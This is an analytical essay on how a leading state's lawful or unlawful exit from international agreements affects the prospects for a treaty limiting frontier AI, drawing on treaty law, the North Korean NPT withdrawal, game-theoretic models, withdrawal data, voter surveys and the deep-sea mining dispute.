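# How a leading power's defection from international agreements affects the prospects for a binding AI treaty

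## Binding agreements and the ways a state can defect from them

An AI treaty here means an agreement under international law in which states accept limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most proposals would cap compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper on how such a treaty might end, imagines that the NATO states and China sign a compute cap, and puts the United States about seven months ahead of China, its closest rival. A treaty would therefore rest on the consent of very few countries, and any of them could refuse to join, or join and later leave. Governments have faced the same problem in agreements on deep-sea mining, climate change and nuclear weapons, and the history of those agreements is the main evidence on how an AI treaty would fare.

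Defection here means any way of escaping an agreement's limits. Some ways are lawful, and whether a defection is lawful affects what the remaining parties may do in response.

### What makes an agreement binding

Most of the rules on treaties come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. A "protocol" can therefore be as binding as a "treaty", but a joint declaration of political intent creates no legal obligation.

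States usually bind themselves in steps. Negotiators settle a text and their governments sign it. Signature authenticates the text and expresses a willingness to continue the process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, but for most major treaties it does not yet bind the state. A state consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament first. A state that missed the signing can accede later, with the same effect as ratification. The treaty enters into force once the conditions in its text are met, typically a set number of ratifications. From then on, each party must perform it in good faith, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to do so.

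A non-party, meaning a state that never joined a treaty or has left it, has no obligations under it unless it consents. Only customary international law binds such a state, which consists of rules that states generally follow because they regard them as law. A treaty rule can become custom over time, as much of the Vienna Convention has. The United States signed the Convention in 1970 and never ratified it, yet lawyers apply most of its rules to American treaties. A cap on AI training would be new, without any such practice to make it custom, so a state that stayed out could lawfully ignore it.

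Verification is how parties check that the others comply, using methods that range from satellite images to on-site inspectors. Enforcement is what the parties or an outside body do to a state that fails to comply, such as imposing sanctions or cutting off benefits. A treaty body is the organisation a treaty sets up to run it, such as the International Seabed Authority. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which all members except five recognised nuclear powers agree not to have nuclear weapons, has no such body, and this mattered when North Korea left. The NPT relies on the IAEA for inspectors and on the UN Security Council for enforcement.

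### The law on leaving

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a party may withdraw from a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Under Article 56, a party may withdraw from a treaty with no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give twelve months' notice.

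North Korea tested this rule in 1997, when it announced that it was quitting the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty without an exit clause. The UN's lawyers replied in a memorandum, printed in the United Nations' *Notification de la Republique populaire democratique de Coree* (1997), that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed. They reasoned that the drafters must have left out an exit clause on purpose, because related human rights treaties of the period contained them, including one negotiated alongside the Covenant. They also concluded that the nature of a human rights treaty did not imply a right to leave. North Korea had never joined the Vienna Convention, but the lawyers applied Article 56 as customary law.

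Security treaties almost always include an exit clause. The usual wording lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its "supreme interests" in danger. Finke finds this clause, with small differences, in the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. The words "if it decides" let the withdrawing state judge its own reasons, though it must usually state them and wait out a notice period, which is three months under the NPT.

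Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out how parties may respond to a material breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured side may terminate or suspend the treaty. In a treaty with more parties, the others may suspend or terminate it by unanimous agreement, and a party that the breach specially affects may suspend it towards the offender alone. If the treaty is one in which a breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party", any other party may suspend its own obligations towards everyone. Disarmament treaties are the standard example, and a cap on frontier AI would very probably qualify, since each state would accept the cap on the understanding that its rivals were observing it too.

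Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances, is much harder to use. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot invoke a change that it caused by its own breach. Finke suggests that an AI agreement might meet the test if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But researchers are already writing about this scenario, and negotiators who had discussed it could hardly claim later that they had not foreseen it.

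### Six kinds of defection

The examples below come mostly from arms control, where Finke's survey of earlier treaties supplies several of them.

| Kind | Example | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out | India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT. | Yes |
| Withdrawal | The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. | Yes, if the state follows the exit rules |
| Suspension | In 2023 Russia stopped taking part in New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, while remaining a party. | Only if the treaty, the other parties' consent or a recognised ground such as material breach permits it |
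| Letting a treaty lapse | New START reached its end date in 2026 and expired. | Yes |
| Breach | The Soviet Union kept a biological weapons programme after joining the ban, as Boris Yeltsin later admitted. | No |
| Defection by proxy | A party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea would be doing this if it gained from seabed mining under licences from the United States, a non-party. | Depends on the treaty's wording |

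Suspension is the hardest of these to judge from outside, because its legality may depend on a disputed fact. Russia justified its suspension by alleging that the United States was not complying. Article 60 gave Russia a ground if this was true and the failure was serious enough, but if the allegation was false, Russia was itself in breach. Suspension also preserves more of the treaty than withdrawal does, because the state remains a party and, under Article 72, must do nothing that would obstruct the treaty's resumption.

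Whether a state can defect by working through a country outside the treaty depends on how the treaty is drafted. The NPT, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), was drafted to close this route. A state without nuclear weapons promises not to receive them from "any transferor whatsoever", which covers suppliers outside the treaty as well as inside it, and not to seek or receive help in making them. Parties also promise not to export nuclear material to any non-nuclear-weapon state without safeguards, whether or not the buyer is a member. Where a treaty has no such language, a party that works through an outsider can argue that it has broken no rule, and the other parties can appeal only to the general duty of good faith. A side agreement with the outsider would not release the party from its earlier promises. Under Article 30 of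 the Vienna Convention, the side agreement governs relations between those two states, but the party's responsibility to the other members of the original treaty is left open.

### Signing without ratifying

A state that signs a treaty and never ratifies it stays out of the treaty, but Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties still obliges it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty is narrower than the treaty's own obligations, and it ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to join, which it can do by letter.

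The practical effect of signing a treaty without ratifying it depends on who the signatory is and on the treaty's entry-into-force rule. IAEA's *Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, a country factsheet, shows that North Korea signed two conventions on nuclear accidents in 1986 but has ratified neither. Both took effect without it. The United States and China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and have not ratified it either, but that treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and both are on the list. A joint statement published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan says the missing ratifications by nuclear-weapon states are holding up the whole treaty. Not ratifying was lawful in both cases, but while it did no visible harm to the nuclear accident conventions, it has helped keep the test-ban treaty from taking effect for three decades.

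### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and accepted IAEA inspections in 1992. In March 1993, after questions arose about whether it was secretly extracting plutonium, it gave notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Its stated reason was the hostility of the United States, which it accused of threatening a pre-emptive nuclear attack, a blockade and military punishment.

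North Korea often serves as the model of a state that leaves an agreement for a reason the other parties reject, but its notice of withdrawal was also defective.

The law professor Kirgis (2003) argued in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that it makes no difference whether the accusations North Korea gave as its reason for withdrawing were true. The exit clause leaves the decision to the withdrawing state. Customary international law may require that state to decide in good faith, but the NPT has no procedure for checking whether it did.

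The arms control lawyers Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, thought the right to withdraw was less absolute. The drafters took the clause from the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests and added requirements to notify the Security Council and state the reasons in writing. Brazil objected that this narrowed the right to leave. The Soviet negotiator agreed that it did, but justified the change by the Council's responsibility for peace. Bunn and Rhinelander concluded that the Council may delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or forbid it.

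The two readings are more compatible than they first appear, since Kirgis also accepted that the Council could treat even a proper withdrawal as a threat to peace. A bad reason leaves the withdrawal in effect but gives the Council grounds to act if its members can agree, which in this case they could not. China opposed a binding demand in 1993, and the Acronym Institute recorded that China and Russia blocked even a statement in 2003.

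Kirgis pointed out that the treaty words the three months' notice as a promise, not as a condition of leaving, so a state that ignores it may owe compensation and still have left the treaty. But VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* reported in April 2003 that Japan still considered North Korea a party because it had not followed the procedure. According to NTI, a research group on nuclear risks, the general view is that the withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003, when three months had passed.

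No one has ever ruled on whether North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT was valid. The Briefing Book's list of 191 parties includes North Korea, with a footnote recording its announcement of withdrawal, and the United States still considers it in violation of the treaty. In May 2026, during a conference to review the NPT, North Korea's UN envoy declared that the country "will not be bound" by the treaty "under any circumstances whatsoever", according to CP24's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026).

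The most defensible reading is that North Korea first breached the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then withdrew from it. Inspectors had found it in violation of its safeguards agreement, and under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention a state that leaves a treaty is still responsible for what it did as a member. The withdrawal was probably lawful once three months had passed. If North Korea had given correct notice from the start, there would be little to dispute, even if its reason for leaving was weak. Other members saw this as a gap in the treaty. Germany proposed in 2004 that a state in violation should lose the right to withdraw, and France proposed that the Security Council could bar a departing state from using nuclear materials and technology it had acquired as a member. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010) records that sanctions came only after North Korea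 tested nuclear weapons, first in 2006 and again in 2009.

### Why a leading power is different

Bunn and Rhinelander feared that North Korea's example would encourage other states to withdraw, but no other state has used the withdrawal clause since. Japan and South Korea, the neighbours with the most to fear, remained members and kept most of the treaty's benefits.

A leading power in a given field is a state with so large a share of the regulated activity that its absence changes what an agreement can achieve. Russia and the United States hold nearly 90 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons, so a limit on warheads that left out either of them would fail to cover a large share of the total. North Korea, with perhaps a few dozen, could leave the NPT without changing what the treaty did for most members.

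Drafters often write this difference into the text. The NPT could enter into force only after the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and any forty other signatories had ratified it. An amendment needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. The five nuclear-weapon states are also the permanent members of the Security Council, so each can veto Council action against itself, whereas North Korea needed China to protect it.

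A party's importance matters much less under the general law of treaties. Under Article 55, a treaty does not end merely because the number of parties falls below the number it needed to take effect, and the article has no special rule for the loss of the largest party. A lawful withdrawal is not a breach, so Article 60 gives the remaining parties no right to suspend the treaty. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, they still owe one another everything they promised, even though the state whose restraint they most wanted has left. They can use the withdrawal clause themselves, agree unanimously to end or suspend the treaty, or argue that circumstances have changed, which is difficult to do successfully.

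## When the other parties hold together and when they follow

When a leading power defects, the remaining parties can keep the limits among themselves, drop them too, or rewrite the terms to win the defector back. If the defector withdrew lawfully, the others usually have to withdraw too before they can drop the limits. The best response depends mostly on how much the limits still benefit the other parties once the leading power has stopped observing them.

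### The smallest coalition that gains

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) analyses choices in which each person either accepts a restraint or does not, and everyone's result depends on how many accept it. Its opening example is professional ice hockey, where players thought it foolish to go without a helmet but did so because the others did. Treaties fit this pattern because, once negotiators have settled a text, a state's only remaining choice is usually whether to join.

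In the hardest version of the problem, each person does better by staying out whatever the others do, yet everyone is better off if all join than if nobody does. Schelling defined k as the size of the smallest group whose members end up better off than if nobody joined, even though outsiders get the benefits for free. A single refusal ruins the agreement if k equals the whole population, but if k is smaller, a group of at least k members still gains, though they may resent the free riders.

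Outsiders harm some agreements more than others. Whalers who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to spread the cost, and ships that use the light without paying take nothing away from those who paid. But if enough outsiders hunt freely, whalers who limit their catch are no better off for it, however many they are. Schelling's example of a harbour lies between the two. The harbour clogs when more than 40 vessels use it at once. If there are 100 owners, 90 of them can agree to sail a third of the time, which puts 30 vessels in the harbour alongside the 10 that ignore the scheme. If there are 120 owners, all of them have to join the scheme.

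Schelling assumed that all participants were alike, but he noted that one with twice the weight could count as two. A leading power's exit is therefore much like several ordinary states leaving at once.

### Why treaties must enforce themselves

States can refuse to sign a treaty, and no police force can make them keep one they have signed. The economist Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, concluded that such treaties have to be self-enforcing, meaning each member must find it worthwhile to stay and comply, given how the others would respond.

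Barrett separated compliance from participation. States mostly comply with the treaties they join, partly because a reputation for breaking promises makes later agreements harder to get. It is much harder to persuade them to join and to deter them from free riding on those who do. Barrett criticised the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, for concentrating on targets and timetables while neglecting how to secure participation. The earlier *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) built two models of such treaties and found that, when many countries share the resource, they could achieve little more than no cooperation would.

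Some international problems need no enforcement. In a coordination game, such as the adoption of a common technical standard, each state wants to do what the others are doing, and a state that left would mainly hurt itself. This section concerns agreements from which each state is tempted to defect. They come in two forms, and the loss of a leading power affects each very differently.

In a shared-benefit problem, each state's restraint helps every state. When one state leaves, the others lose its contribution, but their own restraint still helps them as much as before. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions roughly fits this description. In a rivalry, a state that drops its limits also harms the states that keep theirs, because they fall behind it. Limits on weapons are the usual example.

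Many real problems combine shared benefits with rivalry. Emission cuts mainly bring shared benefits, but when one group of countries makes them, the world price of fossil fuels falls and consumers elsewhere burn more. Energy-intensive production can also move to countries without limits, and this loss of industry adds some rivalry.

### A worked example

Suppose ten states, one leader and nine followers, can each restrain some activity. A follower's restraint gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1 and costs the follower 4. The leader's restraint gives every state 5 and costs the leader 8. With no agreement, every state gets 0.

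If all ten states restrain themselves, each receives a benefit of 14, with 9 coming from the followers and 5 from the leader. After subtracting the cost of its own restraint, each follower is left with 10 and the leader with 6. If the leader leaves and the others hold, each state receives 9. The leader keeps all 9 because it no longer bears a cost, while each follower is left with 5. This is half of what the followers had before, but more than the 0 they would get if no state restrained itself, so they should hold.

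| Situation | Each restrained follower | Leader | All ten states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten restrain themselves | 10 | 6 | 96 |
| Leader leaves, nine followers hold | 5 | 9 | 54 |
| One follower leaves, the rest hold | 9 (the one that left gets 13) | 5 | 90 |
| Rivalry: leader leaves, nine followers hold | −3 | 9 plus the value of the race | depends on the race |
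| Rivalry: leader leaves, followers match | none remain; each gets 0 | the value of the race | depends on the race |

If the leader and followers are also rivals, each restrained follower loses 8 for as long as the leader is unrestrained, because it is falling behind in weapons or in a market. Its payoff from holding drops from 5 to −3. That is worse than having no agreement, so the followers drop their limits and the agreement collapses. They would still gain from holding if the loss were less than 5.

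A rivalry makes an agreement less likely to survive the leader's exit, but it also gives the leader a reason to stay. Without the rivalry, the leader could leave and get 9 instead of 6 while the others carried on. With it, leaving ends the agreement and the leader loses its 6, so it gains only if it values the race itself above 6, perhaps because it expects to win. The reason to stay is weaker if the followers respond slowly. If they need a year to notice the exit and restart their own programmes, the leader gets 9 for that year and a head start.

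A rivalry may also involve only some of the parties. If three of the nine followers compete closely with the leader and drop out after it leaves, the other six still receive 6 each at a cost of 4. They can keep the agreement going, though they gain much less than before.

### Free riding by the followers

Every follower in this example also gains by leaving. If all ten states are in, a follower that quits on its own gets 13 instead of 10. If the leader has already left, it gets 8 instead of 5. Either way, it avoids a cost of 4 and gives up a benefit of 1, for a net gain of 3. The leader gains the same amount by leaving, since it avoids a cost of 8 and gives up a benefit of 5. But the leader's exit takes 5 from every other state, while a follower's takes only 1.

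This temptation can shrink the agreement further after the leader leaves. Suppose that there is no rivalry and that the followers continue only while the agreement leaves them better off than having none. When nine of them hold, one can leave knowing that the other eight will continue, because they still get 4 each. The same is true when eight, seven or six remain. When five remain, each gets 1. If one of them left, the other four would get 0 by continuing and would give up, so the one that left would also get 0. Five is therefore Schelling's k in this example, and it is the only coalition size at which no member wants to leave. The ten states together then get 30, compared with 96 under the full agreement.

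Real groups of states can do better than those in the example if they penalize states that stay outside. In the example, a penalty of more than 3 would remove the gain from leaving, for the leader as much as for a follower. Barrett noted that trade sanctions against non-signatories can make joining resemble a coordination game, in which every state prefers to be inside once enough others are. The threat must be credible, however, so carrying it out must be in the members' interest. Members that depend on the leader's market may not want to cut themselves off from it.

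Conceding can also make sense. If each of the nine followers paid the leader 0.5 to stay, the leader would have 10.5, more than the 9 it could get by leaving, and each follower would have 9.5 instead of 5. But each follower would rather have the other eight pay. Barrett saw this problem in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in which rich countries paid poorer ones to take part. The payments widened participation, but the enforcement problem became how to make the rich countries pay.

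### How often other states follow

States withdraw from treaties rarely but regularly. Between 1945 and 2004, governments gave 1,547 notices of withdrawal from the multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, 191, or about 3.5 per cent, received at least one notice. The notices are concentrated in a small number of treaties, which suggests that a few agreements turn out badly for many members at once. Some withdrawals are routine, as when a state leaves an old convention because it has ratified the replacement. These totals count a small state's exit the same as a great power's, so we cannot tell from them whether other states follow when a leading power withdraws.

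*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. It covers organisations founded by treaty that have at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Most withdrawals involved one state with a particular complaint about one organisation. Clusters of withdrawals often came from a single state cutting its commitments, as Canada did under an austerity budget in the early 2010s, or from a wider upheaval such as the approach of the Second World War.

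One exit does not usually lead to others, but one study found that further exits become more likely when the state that leaves is economically or politically powerful. Its example is the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). The United Kingdom left in 2012, and eight other countries, including France, Portugal and New Zealand, followed by 2017. One explanation is that the British exit reduced the benefits of membership for the remaining members. Another is that the eight countries shared Britain's dissatisfaction and would have left anyway. The history of the International Whaling Commission gives some support to the second kind of explanation, since several whaling states left, without an obvious leader, after the members agreed to ban commercial whaling in 1982.

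UNIDO had already lost a more powerful member, the United States, which announced its withdrawal in 1995 and took away a quarter of the budget. UNIDO responded by cutting staff and restructuring, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2024, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*). Denmark promised additional money, though it was among the eight countries that later followed Britain out. So the largest member's exit did not start a run of departures, but the exit of Britain, a smaller member, may have done so seventeen years later.

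The 2024 study tested whether withdrawals cause organisations to die, using 532 of them from 1909 to 2014. It counted an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, stopped holding full meetings for ten years or dissolved its secretariat, and 136 did. Neither a typical withdrawal nor withdrawals by several states raised the risk of death, but the exit of a founding member multiplied the risk in the following year by about five. The researchers caution that some founders left because the organisation was already failing, so the exit may have been a symptom of that failure.

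Surprisingly, the researchers found that organisations were less likely to die after an economically powerful member left. Of the 51 organisations that lost such a member, five died. The United States withdrew from twelve organisations between 1919 and 2011, none of which died, and it later rejoined six. The researchers suggest that such exits prompt reforms or leave behind members who agree more with one another.

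This is weaker evidence than it seems that a binding agreement would survive. The estimated fall in risk is so extreme probably because no organisation died in the year immediately after a powerful member's exit, and the five deaths came later. The study also counted a state as powerful if its economy was in the top fifth of the membership or among the three largest, a much looser test than having a dominant share of the regulated activity. An organisation can also keep its secretariat and hold regular meetings for decades even if its rules don't restrain its members.

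Organisations that tried to control commodity prices are a closer comparison, because they needed producers to limit supply. Australia produced 30 per cent of the world's bauxite, the ore of aluminium, when it announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association. The association lost money and market power and dissolved later in the decade. The United States and Brazil declined to sign the International Tin Council's renewed agreement in 1982. By 1985 the council could no longer hold up the price of tin, partly because producers outside the agreement were selling too much, and it closed in 1990. These cases resemble Schelling's whalers, whose restraint is worthless once enough outsiders ignore the limit. Weak demand and new technology also hurt the tin council, so the exits were probably only part of the cause of its collapse.

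### The price of leaving

After a state withdrew from a treaty, the other members ratified fewer agreements with it, according to *Damaged Relations*, a study by the political scientist Schmidt that used a dataset of all treaties registered with the United Nations. Schmidt attributes this to the damage withdrawal does to relations with those members. This differs from a general loss of reputation, since outsiders who saw the same exit may not react.

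von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, expect a wider effect. In their view, joining an organisation is a way for a state to tie its own hands, so leaving may make both investors and other governments trust it less. Their 2024 article cites a separate finding that states leaving economic organisations were less likely to make bilateral trade agreements in the following year.

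These are averages over many states, and a leading power may lose less than the average. Its partners have fewer alternatives, and refusing to sign a new agreement with it can hurt them more than it hurts the leading power. There is also no sign that these losses have made exits permanent. About half of the states that withdrew from an organisation later returned, usually after a change of government or reform of the organisation.

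The remaining members have reason to consider conceding because a state that leaves may return, and because many states threaten to leave as a bargaining tactic. By one of von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's estimates, states carry out only about one threat in ten. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver one another's mail. It won lower costs, particularly in relation to China, and cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended.

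Conceding may lead other members to try the same tactic. Research on Britain's departure from the European Union suggests that further exits are more likely when the remaining members accommodate the one that leaves. The EU did not reform itself to keep Britain, the departure was slow and costly, and public support for integration rose in other member states.

### Whether voters want to follow a defector

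The worked example treats each state as a single calculating actor, but a democratic government that matches a defector also needs its voters to accept the decision. Most of the evidence on what voters want comes from climate policy. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) first examined existing polls. In a 2009 survey of the United States and twelve European countries, an average of 79 per cent of respondents said that their side should do as much as it could against climate change, even if others did less. The lowest figure was 61 per cent, in Turkey. In a World Bank survey of sixteen countries about the Copenhagen climate conference, 86 per cent of respondents wanted their country to act whether or not the others reached an agreement, and 8 per cent wanted it to act only if the others did.

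Respondents lose nothing by giving answers like these, so Tingley and Tomz checked whether support fell among people who expected action to raise energy prices. It did not fall in any of the sixteen countries.

Tingley and Tomz then ran an experiment in which 708 American adults read five scenarios and said what the United States should do in each. In the scenarios, most other countries raised or lowered their use of fossil fuels by various amounts. Answers were scored from −100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large cut. The average was 53 when other countries changed nothing. It rose to 64 when they made small cuts and to more than 70 when they made large ones, but stayed at about 53 when they burned more.

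Some participants differed from the average. When other countries increased their use slightly, 7 per cent of participants wanted the United States to do less, but 9 per cent wanted it to do more to make up for the others. Across all five scenarios, 55 per cent never changed their answer and 23 per cent consistently copied other countries. The sample came from an online marketplace for small tasks and had twice as many Democrats as Republicans, though the overall pattern was similar in both parties.

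Participants in the experiment also considered how the United States should respond to a country that had promised to cut its use of fossil fuels and then increased it. Half read that the country had only said it would cut, and half that it had signed a treaty. Hardly anyone in either group wanted to retaliate by burning more. Support for cutting off trade was 37 per cent without a treaty and 51 per cent with one, and support for public criticism rose from 48 to 59 per cent. Many participants were willing to punish the country in other ways, especially if it had broken a legal commitment. The scenario described a breach, however, and voters may be less willing to punish a state that gives notice and withdraws lawfully.

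The answers fit the worked example before the rivalry is added, when followers gain more by keeping to the agreement than by matching the defection. The participants were more cooperative than the example predicts, since most of them did not want to free ride either. The scenarios included no loss comparable to the 8 that a restrained follower loses in a rivalry, and Tingley and Tomz suggested arms control and trade as subjects for later research. An American who would keep cutting emissions while others burned coal might be less willing to accept limits on a weapon that a hostile state was building.

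A government that offers to act if others act may be bargaining sensibly with other governments, but it does not seem to persuade their voters. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten major emitting countries, in which a government's pledge raised support for ambitious climate policy abroad only when it was unconditional.

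Two of these researchers, Aklin and Mildenberger, had already argued in 2020 that free riding is the wrong explanation for most climate policy. In their account, government policy depends mainly on a domestic conflict between groups that would gain from limits and groups that would lose, such as coal producers and their workers. Governments adopt or abandon climate policies as one side or the other gains power, and pay much less attention to other countries than the theory of free riding implies. The polls are consistent with this, since governments have done less than most voters say they want. Tingley and Tomz thought that interest groups might be blocking action, though they also considered that leaders might be holding out for concessions from abroad.

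On the other side, Tingley and Tomz reanalysed a survey of France, Germany, Britain and the United States and found that some respondents preferred climate agreements with many members to agreements with few, whatever the cost to their own household. Voters may think that a broad agreement is fairer and more likely to work. But people can prefer a broad agreement without wanting to abandon a narrow one, and the experiment with 708 Americans suggests that most people would not want to abandon it.

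If Aklin and Mildenberger are right, a leading power's exit affects other countries largely through their domestic politics. Opponents of the agreement's limits can then argue that local firms must compete with unrestrained foreign ones, and the strength of that argument depends on how much those firms lose. In climate policy, the losses fall mainly on a few energy-intensive industries, which supporters of the limits can often outvote. If the whole country stood to fall behind a military rival, opponents would have a much stronger case, and some supporters would probably join them.

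## Seabed mining outside the treaty body

The United States has never joined the treaty that governs mining on the international seabed, even though the other states rewrote the mining rules in 1994 to win its membership. Since 2025 the American government has been preparing to license mining there under its own law, and the treaty's members have so far kept to their rules. The dispute has also produced the main example of defection by proxy, in which a treaty member gains the benefits of defection by cooperating with a non-party.

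### The international seabed and its Authority

States adopted the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, and it took effect in 1994. It covers most uses of the sea, including navigation and fishing, and the zones that coastal states control. Part XI deals with the "Area", the seabed beyond any state's jurisdiction. Commercial interest there centres on polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Many lie in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone of the Pacific, four to five kilometres down.

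Part XI treats the Area and its minerals as the common heritage of humankind, an idea that Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed in 1967. No state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, and states must share the financial benefits of mining equitably, with particular attention to developing countries. The International Seabed Authority, based in Kingston, Jamaica, administers these rules. Every party to the Convention automatically belongs to the Authority, which now has more than 170 members.

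A company that wants to explore the Area needs a contract with the Authority and the sponsorship of a member state, which must make sure the company follows the rules. The Legal and Technical Commission, with 41 experts, examines applications and monitors contractors, and a Council of 36 states makes the decisions. The Authority also reserves some sites for developing countries and for the Enterprise, its own mining arm, which would operate on behalf of all members.

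The Authority adopted rules on exploring for nodules in 2000 and for two other kinds of deposit in 2010 and 2012. It has not finished the exploitation regulations, which would govern commercial mining, and no contractor has yet moved from exploring to mining.

### The concession of 1994

American companies led several of the groups that tested nodule mining in the 1970s, while diplomats were still negotiating the Convention. Congress did not want them to wait, so in 1980 it passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which allowed the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American citizens to explore and mine the international seabed. Congress intended the Act as an interim measure until an acceptable treaty took effect. The Act claims no sovereignty over the seabed and treats mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing.

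Ronald Reagan's government voted against the Convention in 1982, and he announced that he would not sign it. He objected to Part XI, which would have required mining companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise and limited production to protect mines on land. It would also have let other members outvote the United States on the Council and adopt amendments that bound it without its consent. Reagan accepted most of the rest of the Convention as customary law.

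Britain and West Germany also refused to sign the Convention. In 1984 the United States reached an understanding with seven allies, including these two, to avoid licensing the same sites. France and Japan took part even though they had signed the Convention, so the United States has cooperated with signatories on seabed mining since the Convention's early years.

By late 1993 sixty states had ratified the Convention, enough for it to take effect a year later, but nearly all were developing countries. The Authority was about to open without the states that had the technology to mine and the money to fund it. The members had a strong reason to concede, because the original terms would have covered almost no potential miners.

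The resulting 1994 Agreement overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict. It removed the compulsory sale of technology and the limits on production. The Enterprise would have to start through joint ventures, and members would have no duty to finance them. The Agreement reserves a Council seat for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect, so the United States would be guaranteed one if it joined. New voting rules let three of the four major consumer states on the Council block a decision.

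The concession brought in most of the industrial states. Germany joined in 1994, France and Japan in 1996 and Britain in 1997. The United States signed the Agreement, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate with the Convention in 1994. The Senate's foreign relations committee endorsed both treaties in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on them. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators voting, so about a third can block it, and enough of them objected to paying an international body and submitting to its procedures.

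The negotiators of the 1994 Agreement satisfied an American president's objections but could not secure the Senate's consent. They gave up the original terms before they knew whether the United States would ratify. Making the changes conditional on American ratification would have protected them from this, but it would have kept Germany, Britain and other willing states waiting.

Members of the International Seabed Authority are still willing to give the United States a seat on its Council. *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the International Institute for Sustainable Development's report on the July 2026 meetings, records that members elected Italy to the Council on the understanding that it would give up its seat if the United States joined.

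### American applications since 2025

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, is at the centre of the present dispute. Two of its subsidiaries have exploration contracts from the Authority. Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) is sponsored by the Pacific island state of Nauru, now officially Naoero, and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited is sponsored by Tonga. In 2021 Nauru used a clause of the 1994 Agreement that gave the Council two years to complete the exploitation regulations. The Council missed the July 2023 deadline.

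In March 2025, shortly before a Council session ended, the company's American subsidiary announced that it would apply to mine under the 1980 Act. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, replied that unilateral mining would violate international law. On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order, "Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources", directing NOAA to speed up licensing under the Act. The company filed its first applications within days.

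NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), a rule that took effect on 21 January 2026, lets a company apply for an exploration licence and a permit to mine at the same time. Previously a company had to hold the licence before it could apply for the permit. NOAA justified the change by saying that companies now know far more about the seabed and have better technology than in the 1980s. It also cited Congress's finding in the Act that the United States needs minerals whose supply does not depend on other countries' export policies. Of the 24,441 comments on the draft rule, 24,156 opposed mining or the changes and 228 supported them. Most were copies of a few letters, but 1,477 of the 1,736 individual written submissions were also opposed.

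The Metals Company filed a combined application the day after the rule took effect. NOAA found it fully compliant on 28 April, according to Edison's *The Metals Company*, a research note the company paid for. The finding meant that the application contained the required information, but NOAA still had to decide whether to grant it. Later in the year the agency also certified an exploration application from the company, a further step towards a licence. The Center for Biological Diversity and another conservation group sued on 30 September, alleging that NOAA had not released the documents that the Act requires it to make public, according to the Center's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

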